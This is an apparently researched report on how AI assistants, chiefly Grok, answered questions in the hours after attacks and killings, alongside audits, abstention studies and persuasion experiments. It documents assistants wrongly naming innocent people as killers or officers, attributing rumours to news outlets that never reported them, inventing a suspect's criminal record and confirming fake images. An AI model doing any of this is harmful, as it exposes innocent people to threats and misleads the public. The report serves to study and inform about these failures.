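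Other researchers think that NewsGuard's methods exaggerate the problem. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites 33 per cent of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, objects that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. The article's own test, in April 2025, put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Only 5 per cent of the 416 answers supported the false claim.

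Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since some of the 13 concerned claims that major news outlets had thoroughly debunked. The chatbots rarely cited the pro-Kremlin sites except when asked about a detail that no reputable source had covered. That is somewhat reassuring about propaganda in general, but in the first hour after an attack, no reputable source has covered the attacker's identity either. The researchers also asked each question several times, and Gemini's answers about whether a claim was true differed in 17 per cent of comparisons, so two neighbours who ask about the same stabbing may get different answers.

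The newest of these tests had better results. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had promoted. They left out questions from people trying to spread the story. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the claims and left false information unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that search engines put above their results did worse than both. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. However, NewsGuard had already written a fact-check of each story, and Russia's responsibility for the shelling was on record.

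### When no answer exists yet

All of these audits, like the Stanford-led test, mainly use questions with published answers. Forty minutes after an attack, nobody has published the attacker's identity, so the assistant should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for this ability, lists six situations in which a model should abstain. The question of who the attacker was fits at least two of them, because the answer is unknown and the event is more recent than the model's training data. A leading version of the question also fits a third, the false premise.

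Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, studied whether searching makes models less likely to decline to answer. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" With search, the models answered 69 per cent of the answerable questions correctly, up from 56 per cent without it, but declined to answer only 48 per cent of the unanswerable ones, down from 55 per cent.

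The second result is weaker than it looks because one small model, Hermes3-3B, did much worse with search and pulled the average down. The other eight abstained on 50 per cent of the unanswerable questions with search and 53 per cent without. On questions with unknown answers, the type closest to an information void, these eight abstained about 63 per cent of the time either way. Search lowered their abstention rate more on questions with a false premise, from 68 to 64 per cent. It is more worrying that the models tried to answer more than a third of the questions with unknown answers, with or without search.

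These models included GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, which are now old, and they mostly searched Wikipedia. It is also easier to recognize that nobody knows who will win a future World Cup than that the attacker in a stabbing an hour ago is not yet publicly known, because somebody does know who the attacker is and thousands of people online claim to know.

Xie and colleagues also found that models declined to answer more often when the search results included a page saying that the answer was unknown. A police statement that the suspect's background is unconfirmed could have the same effect, because it gives the assistant a reliable source to find and repeat.

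Models behave similarly when they check claims rather than answer questions. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) let models reply that there was not enough information, but they still gave a verdict on about 90 per cent of claims, often without the relevant evidence. Their verdicts were usually accurate when they had that evidence.

*Fact-check?* (2026) cites research in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts on X that users had asked Grok about. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 58 per cent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59 per cent of the time. By that standard, its judgement was about as good as theirs. But Grok typically replies within seconds, while a fact-checker can wait hours after a stabbing before publishing a verdict.

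None of these studies asked assistants about a real attack before officials had described the attacker. A daily test like the Stanford-led one could be adapted to ask the same question every few minutes after an attack and save the search results. The researchers would have to mark each answer against what was public at that moment, not what came out later. An assistant that called the Belfast attacker a migrant after 40 minutes would have turned out to be right, but only by luck, since the police had not yet announced an arrest, and the same guess about Southport would have been false.

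## Attacks and deaths that AI assistants have misreported

Researchers have not yet systematically tested assistants in the first hours after a real attack, but people ask them about every attack, and some of the answers are on record. Most of the known errors are Grok's, partly because it replies in public on X while other assistants mostly answer in private. These errors don't show that Grok is worse than its rivals, and it was one of the most accurate assistants in the Stanford-led test. After some of the errors, innocent people received threats, and two of them went into hiding. No documented case shows that an assistant's error caused a physical assault.

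### The killing of Henry Nowak and the Southampton riot

On the night of 3 December 2025, Vickrum Digwa stabbed Henry Nowak, an 18-year-old student, on a street in Southampton, England. Digwa lied to the police, saying that Nowak had attacked and racially abused him. The officers acted on the lie and handcuffed and arrested Nowak as he lay dying, telling them he could not breathe. In May 2026 a jury convicted Digwa of murder.

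Police released bodycam footage of the arrest on the evening of Monday 1 June, after a judge sentenced Digwa to life in prison, according to Police Professional's *NPCC race guidance under review as Nowak crisis deepens*. In the footage, Nowak says "I've been stabbed" and an officer replies, "I don't think you have mate."

The anger that followed was about a real event. The chief constable apologised to Nowak's family that week, and Reuters' *UK police watchdog probes two officers over handling of Henry Nowak case* (2026) reports that the police watchdog was investigating two officers by 1 July. The judge cited a pathologist's view that Nowak would have died however quickly he received treatment, but viewers of the footage might well conclude that the officers' delay killed him.

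On Tuesday evening, a protest outside Southampton's central police station became a riot. Michigan Public's *In Britain, video of a dying teen handcuffed by police sparks outrage* (2026) describes rioters throwing bricks and bins at police and chanting "I can't breathe". The far-right activist Tommy Robinson addressed the crowd, and Nigel Farage, leader of Reform UK, had urged the public to respond with "pure, cold rage". Adnkronos' *Violent protests in Southampton over Nowak case, 11 officers injured* (2026) reports that rioters damaged residents' homes and vehicles and a police dog was among the injured. By early August, 34 people were facing charges.

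The Sikh Federation, which represents British Sikhs, reported a rise in hate crimes against Sikhs after the trial. Digwa is a Sikh, so this hostility did not depend on misidentifying the killer.

### How the wrong officers got the blame

The police did not publish the names of the four officers who had gone to the scene. Six months after the killing, this created an information void about the people in the video rather than the murderer. The void after most attacks closes within a day or two, but this one would not, because the police had reasons to keep the names private.

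Social media users wrongly named the officers as Christi Hill and Tristan Parsons. Hill had left the force in April 2024, 20 months before the murder, and Parsons was abroad when it happened. The photographs in the posts appear to come from old articles about the pair's nomination for a police bravery award, according to Full Fact's *Incorrect names for police officers involved in Henry Nowak arrest circulate online*.

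A shared surname may explain the mistake. On 29 May the Daily Echo, a local newspaper, reported that a "PC Parsons" had first handcuffed Nowak. Anyone who searched for a Hampshire officer with that fairly common surname could have found Tristan Parsons pictured with Hill in the award coverage. The rumour about Hill may have begun with that photograph.

Hill first noticed the posts at about 3 am on Tuesday, a few hours after the police released the footage. In Full Fact's *‘It escalated to a quite horrendous point’*, she recalls that a few posts used an old photograph to link her to the arrest. People wrote that she should not be alive, and others tried to find her family.

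Baggs, Maitlis and Sopel report in *How Elon Musk doxxed an innocent man to ‘create havoc’* that Musk, who owns X and has about 240 million followers there, asked "When is this scumbag going to prison?" about a man whom users had wrongly identified as one of the officers. The article does not show Musk doxxing the man (publishing his private details), since the name and picture were already circulating, but Musk did show them to a far larger audience.

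Other people published the home addresses of some wrongly named officers online, according to GB News' *Police officer receives death threats after being wrongly identified*.

### What Grok confirmed

X users also asked Grok who the officers in the video were, and it named Hill and Parsons. In *Woman falsely identified as officer in Nowak case 'scared for safety'*, the BBC's Devlin, Nguyen and Rhoden-Paul describe seeing such replies from Tuesday. Hill told them that Grok "would answer and confirm" that she was the arresting officer, and that this was "fuelling the fire". In a LinkedIn statement quoted by V2 Radio, she said that her name and image were circulating on social media "and now by AI platforms such as Grok".

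Her word "now" suggests that people made the accusation first and Grok repeated it. How much Grok added is less clear. Hill told Full Fact that she saw one or two nasty comments at first and that thousands of people joined in four to five hours later. Grok's replies could have helped the rumour grow during those hours. But she told the BBC that it was "an onslaught from the beginning", which leaves less time for Grok to have made a difference. Nobody has published when Grok replied or how many people read its replies, though X could settle both points from its records.

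What happened to Parsons gives a stronger reason to think that posts by people were enough. On Tuesday the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told MPs that an officer unrelated to the case had received death threats and had been "forced to relocate, to protect himself and his family", according to the Home Office's *Home Secretary statement on Henry Nowak*. She did not name him, but he was presumably Parsons. The Grok replies that the BBC describes date from the same day, so they could have contributed to his move only if Grok posted them in the first hours of that day.

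The police moved Hill to a safe house too. She saw what people were posting about her but could not know whether those who threatened her had read Grok's answers. At most, her evidence supports the claim that Grok made a dangerous rumour look independently verified. She would probably have received threats without Grok's answers, though perhaps fewer.

On Thursday, two days after the first errors, Grok posted that it had "incorrectly named" Hill and had made a "mistake in visual identification". That explanation may be wrong, because a language model asked about an earlier answer usually has no record of how it produced that answer, so it writes a plausible reason. Grok may have compared faces, or it may have repeated the names from posts it found.

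Grok's correction was also less likely to reach people than a newspaper's would be. Michigan Public first ran a headline that placed rioting "across Britain", then changed it to say that the unrest was in Southampton, so anyone who opened the article after that saw the right version. Grok's correction was a new reply in a different thread, and people who had read the first reply had no particular reason to see it.

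Hampshire police warned that people were "sharing names that are simply not true" but did not say which. The Hampshire Police Federation, a staff association, told Full Fact that neither Hill nor Parsons had been involved. The force may have worried that ruling people out one by one would help users find the real officers. That concern is reasonable for serving officers, but it hardly applies to someone who had left the force long before the murder. A public denial from the force would also have given Grok a reliable source to find.

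There is no evidence that the false names caused the riot. The crowd gathered at a police station because of real footage, and it attacked the police there, not Hill or Parsons. The names and the riot arose from the same anger, and the footage, the speeches and the protest would still have happened without Grok's replies.

### The shooting of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, an American conservative activist, at a university in Utah. The authorities did not name the suspect, Tyler Robinson, until the morning of 12 September.

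Meanwhile, people on X accused Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto. Grok repeated the claim. According to the news agency AFP, the chatbot described him as a registered Democrat from Utah and attributed the identification to CNN and The New York Times, neither of which had reported it. The false attributions made a rumour look like established news. The party label also gave people grieving for a conservative activist a political party to blame as well as a man.

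CBS News found ten Grok posts that named the wrong suspect before Robinson's name came out. Grok eventually posted a correction, but Mallinson's name and face were already spreading. He said he was shocked to find thousands of posts calling him the killer. As in Southampton, the accusation came from people, and it is unclear how many would have dropped it if Grok had posted that nobody knew who the killer was.

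CBS News reported that Google's AI Overviews also wrongly identified the last person to question Kirk before the shooting as the person of interest the FBI was seeking. Many news reports about the event named him, so the error probably came from confusing two people in the same story. The false summary had disappeared by the next morning.

Some assistants denied that Kirk was dead. CBS News counted a dozen Grok posts from the day after the shooting that said he was alive. When a user showed Grok a real video of the shooting, it called the video a "meme edit" and said Kirk was fine. Another public reply bot, Perplexity's account on X, described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about Kirk's death was fabricated. Perplexity said that the bot lacked recent improvements to its technology and removed it from X.

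These denials confused people, but they are less likely to get someone hurt than naming the wrong suspect. A person who believes Kirk is alive has nobody to take revenge on. Denials are still dangerous because they can support a story that somebody staged the attack.

### Faces that AI invented

The FBI published blurry photographs of a person of interest in the Kirk case, and social media users sharpened them with AI tools. These tools cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded, so they fill the gaps with what similar photographs usually contain, and the resulting face is partly a guess. One version made the suspect look much older than Robinson, who was 22. A sheriff's office in Utah shared a sharpened picture and then warned that it appeared to be AI-enhanced. The blur in the original photographs at least gave viewers a reason to doubt a resemblance.

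An officer of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026, and eyewitness footage showed him in a mask. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, records that X users asked Grok to "unmask" him. Grok produced an image of a face, but it had no information about what the mask covered, so everything below the eyes was made up.

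The picture spread with a false name, "Steve Grove". According to the database, the picture and name allegedly led to harassment of at least two uninvolved men, the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune and the owner of a gun shop in Missouri. PolitiFact reported that the Star Tribune was among the news outlets that identified the officer as Jonathan Ross.

Here Grok supplied a face that had not existed before, whereas in Southampton it confirmed one that people had already chosen. The database does not attribute the name to Grok, so it may well have come from people. A false name is more dangerous when it comes with a picture, because readers can look for a match, and if the name is common enough, they are likely to find somebody who fits both.

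### A real suspect with an invented past

An assistant can name the right person and still give false reasons for an attack. After a gunman killed two firefighters in Coeur d'Alene, Idaho, on 29 June 2025, the authorities identified him as 20-year-old Wess Roley, who had died at the scene. PolitiFact's *Grok made up details about Idaho shooting suspect Wess Roley* examined a Grok answer that listed a "prior arrest for assault in 2024" for attacking a woman with a knife. Screenshots of the answer went viral, but a national check of adult records found no criminal history for Roley.

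Roley was dead, so nobody could attack him over the arrest Grok invented, but a false record still changes who else seems responsible. Readers who believe that a man with a recent knife attack on his record was free to shoot firefighters may blame the judge who released him or the police who failed to watch him. An invented immigration history would have directed blame at a group, as the false story about the Southport attacker did.

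### The Bondi Beach shooting

On 14 December 2025 two gunmen, a father and son, killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Ahmed al-Ahmed, a Syrian-born shop owner, wrestled a gun from one of them, and a bystander filmed it.

Gizmodo and TechCrunch reported that Grok misidentified al-Ahmed in one photograph as an Israeli hostage and, in another reply, credited the rescue to "Edward Crabtree", supposedly an IT professional. Crabtree seems to be a fictitious person from a barely functioning website that may have been AI-generated. Grok later identified al-Ahmed correctly and attributed the confusion to viral posts.

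Misidentifying a hero could do harm even though nobody wants to attack one. Al-Ahmed is a Muslim, and the gunmen had attacked Jews in the name of an Islamist cause, so his actions were the best-known evidence that day against blaming Muslims in general. Grok credited them to a man with an English name. Nobody can say whether this made any reader more hostile to Muslims.

The most harmful Bondi error concerned Arsen Ostrovsky, the wounded survivor shown in a fake image having stage blood applied to his face. Grok told users who asked that the image was authentic, but according to NewsGuard, someone had made it with Google's image generator. The image had millions of views, and many of the people who abused Ostrovsky may never have seen Grok's answer.

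Social media users also misidentified one of the Sydney gunmen, Naveed Akram, by circulating photographs of a different man in the city with the same name. The man received threats and made a video asking people to stop. His experience was much like Hill's, except that no AI assistant is known to have confirmed the mistake, which is a good reason to doubt that threats of this kind depend on AI.

### Real events passed off as old ones, and the reverse

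Users ask Grok about videos more than almost anything else after an attack, and its errors go in two directions:

| Event | What the video showed | What Grok answered |
|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | Khartoum airport in Sudan | A missile strike on a Pakistani air base |
| India–Pakistan conflict, May 2025 | A burning building in Nepal | Probably Pakistan's response to Indian strikes |
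| London protest, September 2025 | Police and protesters clashing that afternoon | An anti-lockdown protest in 2020 |
| Bondi Beach, December 2025 | Al-Ahmed disarming a gunman | A man climbing a palm tree |
| Iran war, March 2026 | Missiles falling, apparently AI-generated | In English, Iranian strikes on Israel; in Arabic, Gaza |

When Grok presents old or fake footage as new, it can make people want to avenge an attack that never happened. Its errors about India and Pakistan, which AFP reported, were of this kind. Both governments had far better sources than a chatbot, so the errors were more likely to have affected the public. There is no evidence that anyone was attacked because of them.

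In the London case, by contrast, Grok wrongly treated new footage as old. The footage came from a large far-right march on 13 September 2025, at which 26 police officers were injured. Grok's answer implied that somebody had reused old pictures to make the marchers look violent, which would itself have been a grievance. The Metropolitan Police replied on X that the footage was from Whitehall that day. This correction worked better than the one in the Nowak case in one respect, because it addressed the exact claim.

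ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) describes the missile video in the last row of the table. The English answer gave the strikes a specific date. Two people checking the same video in different languages could have received different answers and felt equally well informed.

Grok also gave inaccurate and conflicting fact-checks during the earlier conflict between Israel and Iran, according to *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025). The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) collected about 130,000 posts for the study, a number that shows how heavily people relied on Grok but is not a count of errors. The problem persisted when the United States and Israel struck Iran in 2026. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that X had its busiest day ever on 2 March, two days after the strikes began,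 while many users were seeing fake footage posted by people who earn money from views.

### How many crises involved an assistant

CETaS counted at least 15 crises from July 2024 to December 2025. The count covers AI-generated pictures, songs and videos as well as wrong answers from assistants, so assistants did not necessarily give wrong answers in all of them.

"At least" is also important, because the researchers looked for crises in which AI had played a part. They did not check how many attacks in those 18 months had no AI involvement, so readers cannot tell from the count how common the problem is.

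Very little of Full Fact's sample was chatbot text, which suggests that assistants account for a small share of the AI falsehoods that fact-checkers examine. But fact-checkers see a wrong answer in a private chat only if the user shares it.

### Threats without a known assault

In the cases above, assistants or pictures they made wrongly linked at least six real people to a killing: Hill, Parsons, Mallinson, the man who questioned Kirk, and the two men named Grove. None of them is reported to have been physically attacked. Hill and Parsons fled their homes, which is the closest any of these cases came to an assault, but people had already targeted both of them in posts. In Belfast, rioters attacked homes, but the Gemini screenshots that circulated beforehand did not name anyone, and nothing connects the screenshots to a particular attacker.

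Six people are too few to offer much reassurance. Even if each had faced a 40 per cent chance of assault, all six would still have had about a 5 per cent chance of escaping it (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). The real risk is surely much lower, because users wrongly accuse strangers after many major incidents and assaults on the accused seem to be rare. Some of these six also had protection that others might lack. The police moved Hill to a safe house, and Mallinson lived in a different country from the people angriest about Kirk's death.

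An assistant's role in causing an assault could also go unnoticed because its answer was private. If a man asked an assistant who had carried out a stabbing and then attacked the innocent person it named, reporters would probably assume that social media was to blame. Detectives could find out whether the assistant was the source by checking the attacker's chat history as well as his posts, and comparing when he got the answer with when he first saw the name elsewhere.

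## Whether AI makes false accusations spread faster and further

People can spread a false accusation widely without AI, since all they need is a name. On 17 October 2026 a pickup truck drove onto a field at a sports complex in Wichita, Kansas, during a soccer match, killing two people and injuring ten. By the next night social media users were naming a sheriff's deputy as the driver. Salina Post's *False social media claim on driver in deadly Wichita soccer field incident* (2026) quotes the sheriff's office denying this. According to Salina Post's *Police respond to rumors in deadly soccer complex investigation* (2026), police released the actual driver because they lacked probable cause to arrest her. They were still investigating, so the crash may not have been an attack. Neither article mentions AI.

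AI could still add to the spread in three ways. An assistant can repeat a false claim privately to everyone who asks about the same attack. A public reply bot can post an answer that users then share as proof. Websites and accounts can use AI to turn a rumour into articles, pictures and videos, as Channel3Now may have done. Inauthentic accounts, like those active after the Liverpool crash, can then spread the results.

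### How many people ask an assistant for news

In a 2026 survey, 10 per cent of people said they used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figure was 17 per cent among the youngest adults. Only 1 per cent of people called chatbots their main source of news.

Social media reaches far more people than chatbots do. The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports from the same survey that 54 per cent got news from social media and video networks. Including chatbots raised the total only to 56 per cent, so most people who ask a chatbot about the news also see it on social media. After an attack, they have probably had a chance to see the rumour there before they ask a chatbot.

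People who do ask a chatbot may rely heavily on its answer. About a third of those who use chatbots for news ask them to assess how reliable a source is, and 44 per cent of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17 per cent of non-users. Across 27 countries and territories, 9 per cent of all respondents used chatbots for news and 4 per cent said they always or often clicked through to the original source, so fewer than half of users do so regularly.

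A weekly average may understate how many people ask in the hours after an attack, when many want the same fact. But Google turns off its AI Overviews for some searches about breaking news and shows links to news reports instead. This means fewer people could see the same false summary, though the one about the man who questioned Charlie Kirk shows that false summaries can still appear.

### The same wrong name for everyone who asks

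Errors are correlated when people who ask separately tend to get the same wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 people ask who carried out an attack, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting a wrong name. If the errors were independent, about 500 people would get wrong names, and the names would vary. If everyone got the same answer, there would be a 95 per cent chance that nobody got a wrong name and a 5 per cent chance that all 10,000 got the same wrong name.

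The average is 500 people in both cases, but the correlated error is more dangerous. A crowd needs a shared target, and 10,000 people who have the same name are more likely to include someone who attacks than 500 people who have dozens of different names. Two neighbours who get the same name from the same assistant may also mistake the match for confirmation.

Rumours started by people often conflict, as they did after the Liverpool crash, and anyone who sees several versions has a reason to doubt them all. But rumours can also converge on one version, especially with a platform's help, as when X listed the invented Southport name as a trending topic.

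Real assistants fall between the two extremes in the example. People word their questions differently, search results change from minute to minute, and Gemini sometimes gives contradictory answers to the same question. But the same error can appear in several companies' products at once because they search the same web. NewsGuard asked 11 chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed China sending military aid to Iran in June 2025. Six days after the false claim first appeared, six of the 11 repeated it as fact. The X accounts of Grok and Perplexity also did so.

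Checking with a second assistant therefore gives some protection, but less than asking an independent witness. In *@Grok Is This True?*, an analysis of fact-checking requests on X, Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 per cent of the posts both rated and gave opposite verdicts on 13.6 per cent. These figures include both correct and wrong verdicts, so they do not measure how often the two assistants make the same mistake.

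Fake articles can also lead several assistants to make the same error. Full Fact found a chatbot citing the kind of invented news stories that the charity regularly debunks. The charity then published corrections and asked its questions again. For one claim, about AI-made images of Earth, Grok and one Gemini model now used the correction, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

When an AI gives many people the same answer, that helps if the answer is right. In *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), ASL19 counted Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, its Persian-language fact-checking service. There were three on 27 February 2026, 147 the next day, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and 214 the day after. Many of the replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff at a girls' school in Minab. Some people claimed that videos of the school came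 from Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok cited Factnameh's work tracing key footage to Minab.

ASL19's figures show that one published check can reach people in many languages within a day. They do not measure how often Grok was wrong about the war, because ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned its own service. Some fact-checkers prevent their checks from spreading this way, perhaps without meaning to. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6 per cent of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' software from reading their sites, and another 22.6 per cent did not know whether they did.

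### Grok's answers as public proof

Between February and September 2025, X users made about 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity to check claims, according to Renault and his colleagues. These requests were 7.6 per cent of all interactions with the two bots. Indicator's *Grok is this true* gives almost 1.4 million from another version of the study, so the total depends on what counts as a request.

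More recently, *Fact-check?* sampled a random tenth of the replies that tagged Grok with phrases such as "is this true" in January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 480,000 in total, or roughly 8,000 a day. Grok took a median of 59 seconds to reply. It declined to judge only 2.1 per cent of the posts for which the researchers recovered an answer. About 30 per cent of its answers named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

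Speed matters because other checks are slow. Only 3.3 per cent of the posts in the study had a visible Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. For several hours after an attack, Grok's reply may therefore be the only verdict attached to a post. X has since started limiting Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which may well include the hours after a major attack.

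Few people see a typical Grok reply. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025, the first months after X introduced the feature. The median reply had 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies. People who wanted something verified asked a median of six hours after the original post, so in most cases the claim had already had time to spread before Grok commented on it.

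The median is a poor guide to the worst case, however, because a single reply can spread much further than the rest. The original reply's count also leaves out people who see a screenshot of it elsewhere. Even a private chat can become public this way, as when the Belfast group circulated Gemini's supposed answer. Nobody has published audience figures for the replies that named the wrong officers in the Nowak case.

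X users call on Grok to win arguments, sometimes by correcting false claims. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) collected 50 such corrections, ten of which concerned claims that somebody had staged or fabricated a mass shooting. A reply bot can therefore help to stop an accusation against survivors, provided it answers correctly.

Grok may also draw people away from slower checks such as Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, which found that in the three months after Grok arrived on X, people requested, wrote and rated fewer notes than expected from the earlier trend. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this is only moderate evidence that Grok was the cause. If it was, human contributors now do less to counter Grok's wrong answers.

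### Anti-immigration videos made abroad

In May 2026 the BBC traced AI-generated videos about immigration in Britain to people in other countries. Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* reports that a page called "Britain Today" was run from Sri Lanka, according to Facebook's information about it. Connected accounts operated from the United States, Vietnam, the Maldives and elsewhere. Their videos showed decaying British cities and Sharia law in Parliament.

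Daily FT describes the material as designed to attract engagement. This suggests the motive was money, since platforms pay some creators according to their audience and a page owner in Sri Lanka has little to gain from British immigration policy. A similar page targeted Australia. AAP FactCheck's *Foreign Facebook page using AI-generated women to stir immigration outrage* found that "Inside Australia", also run from Sri Lanka, posted videos of AI-generated young women complaining about immigrants at protests. Some of the videos had more than a million views, and many commenters seemed to think the women were real.

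AI makes this business cheaper because someone can generate a video of a protester with an Australian accent without hiring an actor or visiting Australia. The videos described in these reports do not accuse anyone of a particular attack, but they attract an audience that already wants such stories. After a stabbing, the same page could tell that audience the wrong name for the attacker within minutes.

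### Fake pictures of real riots in France

On 17 October 2026, protests over living costs and conditions in schools led to rioting and looting in Paris and other French cities. That evening Dominique Rizet, a police and justice consultant for the television channel BFMTV, said on air that he had just read a police message about a couple aged 80 whom attackers had supposedly robbed and left almost naked on the Place de la République. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) found no confirmation of the story.

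The same day, an Israeli account posted a picture of such a couple on X. The picture's makers later told the BBC they had used ChatGPT. Summers's *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* reports that the original post carried an AI label, but other users shared the picture without one. EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026) reports that one post had passed three million views by 19 October. The Paris prosecutor's office said it had received no report of the assault.

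AI generated the picture, but a television consultant and large accounts brought the story much of its audience. *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* (Loupia, 2026) describes elected politicians and a police union sharing other AI-made protest pictures without checking them. *Fake et intox record ont cherché à ternir les manifs en France* (Zaki, 2026) adds that footage from Albania and ordinary rumours also circulated, mainly through the news channel CNews. Old foreign footage could make the protesters look worse without AI.

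The fakes also gave politicians a reason to question real evidence. After Donald Trump blamed the riots on Muslim migrants without evidence, President Emmanuel Macron replied that people had seen AI-generated images of "scenes that never actually happened in France", according to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026). He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. Marine Le Pen, the far-right leader, accused him of conspiracy theories, according to Politis' *«Ανόητα σχόλια»* (2026).

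Macron was right that some pictures were fake, and he is not known to have dismissed any particular real recording. But real footage also showed people throwing stones at police vehicles. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, argues that a general accusation of fakery can make viewers doubt such recordings too. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit this doubt gives to people who want to deny the truth. After an attack, such doubt would help anyone who wanted to claim that the victims were actors.

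### What a shorter doubling time would do

An illustrative example shows why a small change in speed could matter. Suppose the number of people who have heard a rumour doubles at regular intervals throughout the information void. Then:

growth = 2^(length of the void ÷ doubling time)

| Doubling time | Length of void | Number of doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 6 hours | 6 | 64-fold |
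| 45 minutes | 6 hours | 8 | 256-fold |
| 45 minutes | 4.5 hours | 6 | 64-fold |

If 100 people know the rumour at the start, 6,400 know it six hours later at the slower speed and 25,600 at the faster one. Publishing the facts an hour and a half earlier would cancel the difference.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much AI changes the doubling time of a rumour. In the model, there are always new people to tell, but a real rumour slows down once most of the interested audience has heard it. Real rumours also grow in jumps, such as when Tommy Robinson posted about the Belfast attack. They don't stop when the facts come out, as the false claims about the Liverpool driver showed. People who hear a rumour also don't necessarily believe it or act on it.

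In the example, when the number of people who know the rumour doubles every hour, each of them tells one new person an hour on average. For the number to double every 45 minutes, each would have to tell about 1.5. If only one person in ten asked an AI assistant, and only those people spread the rumour more as a result, each of them would have to tell about six new people an hour. Private answers are unlikely to have that effect, but a reply or a picture that a very large account shares might.

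Good answers from AI assistants would slow the rumour. If one person in ten asked an assistant, learned that nobody knew who the attacker was, and so didn't share the rumour, it would grow 47-fold in six hours instead of 64-fold (1.9⁶ ≈ 47). This is probably optimistic, since some of them would share it anyway.

### Whether demand limits misinformation more than supply

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that people had exaggerated the danger of AI-generated misinformation. They pointed out that false stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them. A small group with strong political views or little trust in the news consumed most of them, by choice. Making more false stories would therefore change little unless demand grew or somebody found a way to reach a larger audience.

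Much of the later evidence fits this. The typical Grok reply reaches almost nobody, and the French picture reached millions only through other people's accounts. In Wichita and Southport, people made the false accusation themselves. Assistants may even reduce the spread of falsehoods when they replace a worse source, such as the ordinary search results they outperformed in the NPR and NewsGuard test.

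The argument is less convincing for assistants than for fake articles and pictures, because an assistant also distributes what it writes. Its users can see a false claim just by asking a question, without following a partisan account or belonging to a hostile group, and the share who ask for news rose by almost half in a year. The Australian videos are also a partial exception, because a foreign page found a large audience for people who did not exist, although it did so by giving viewers something they already wanted.

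Simon and his colleagues were mainly discussing what people read over months, when reliable news is easy to find. During an information void, almost everyone wants an answer, so a lack of demand does little to limit the spread of false ones. But false answers are usually plentiful then too. False claims about the Southport attacker reached a huge audience with no AI assistant known to be involved, which left little room for AI to enlarge that audience.

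## Whether AI makes false accusations more convincing

Someone who asks an AI assistant about a rumour may not believe the answer. The assistant could persuade them with facts and reasons that make the accusation seem sound. They might also trust its confirmation more than a stranger's because it looks neutral and well sourced, or believe it because it agrees with what they already suspect. Researchers know most about persuasion by argument, which probably matters least in the first hours after an attack, because people who ask who did it usually want a short answer rather than a debate.

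### Persuasion by argument

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to one of 19 language models instructed to change their mind. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues.

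The leading models of the time moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

The most persuasive models made the largest number of factual claims. Instructing a model to supply facts and evidence worked better than the seven other strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to moral values. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

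Overall, 81 per cent of those claims were accurate, but the methods that raised persuasion tended to lower accuracy. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one without that instruction. More likely, a model that produces many claims runs short of true ones, and the user cannot tell which are false.

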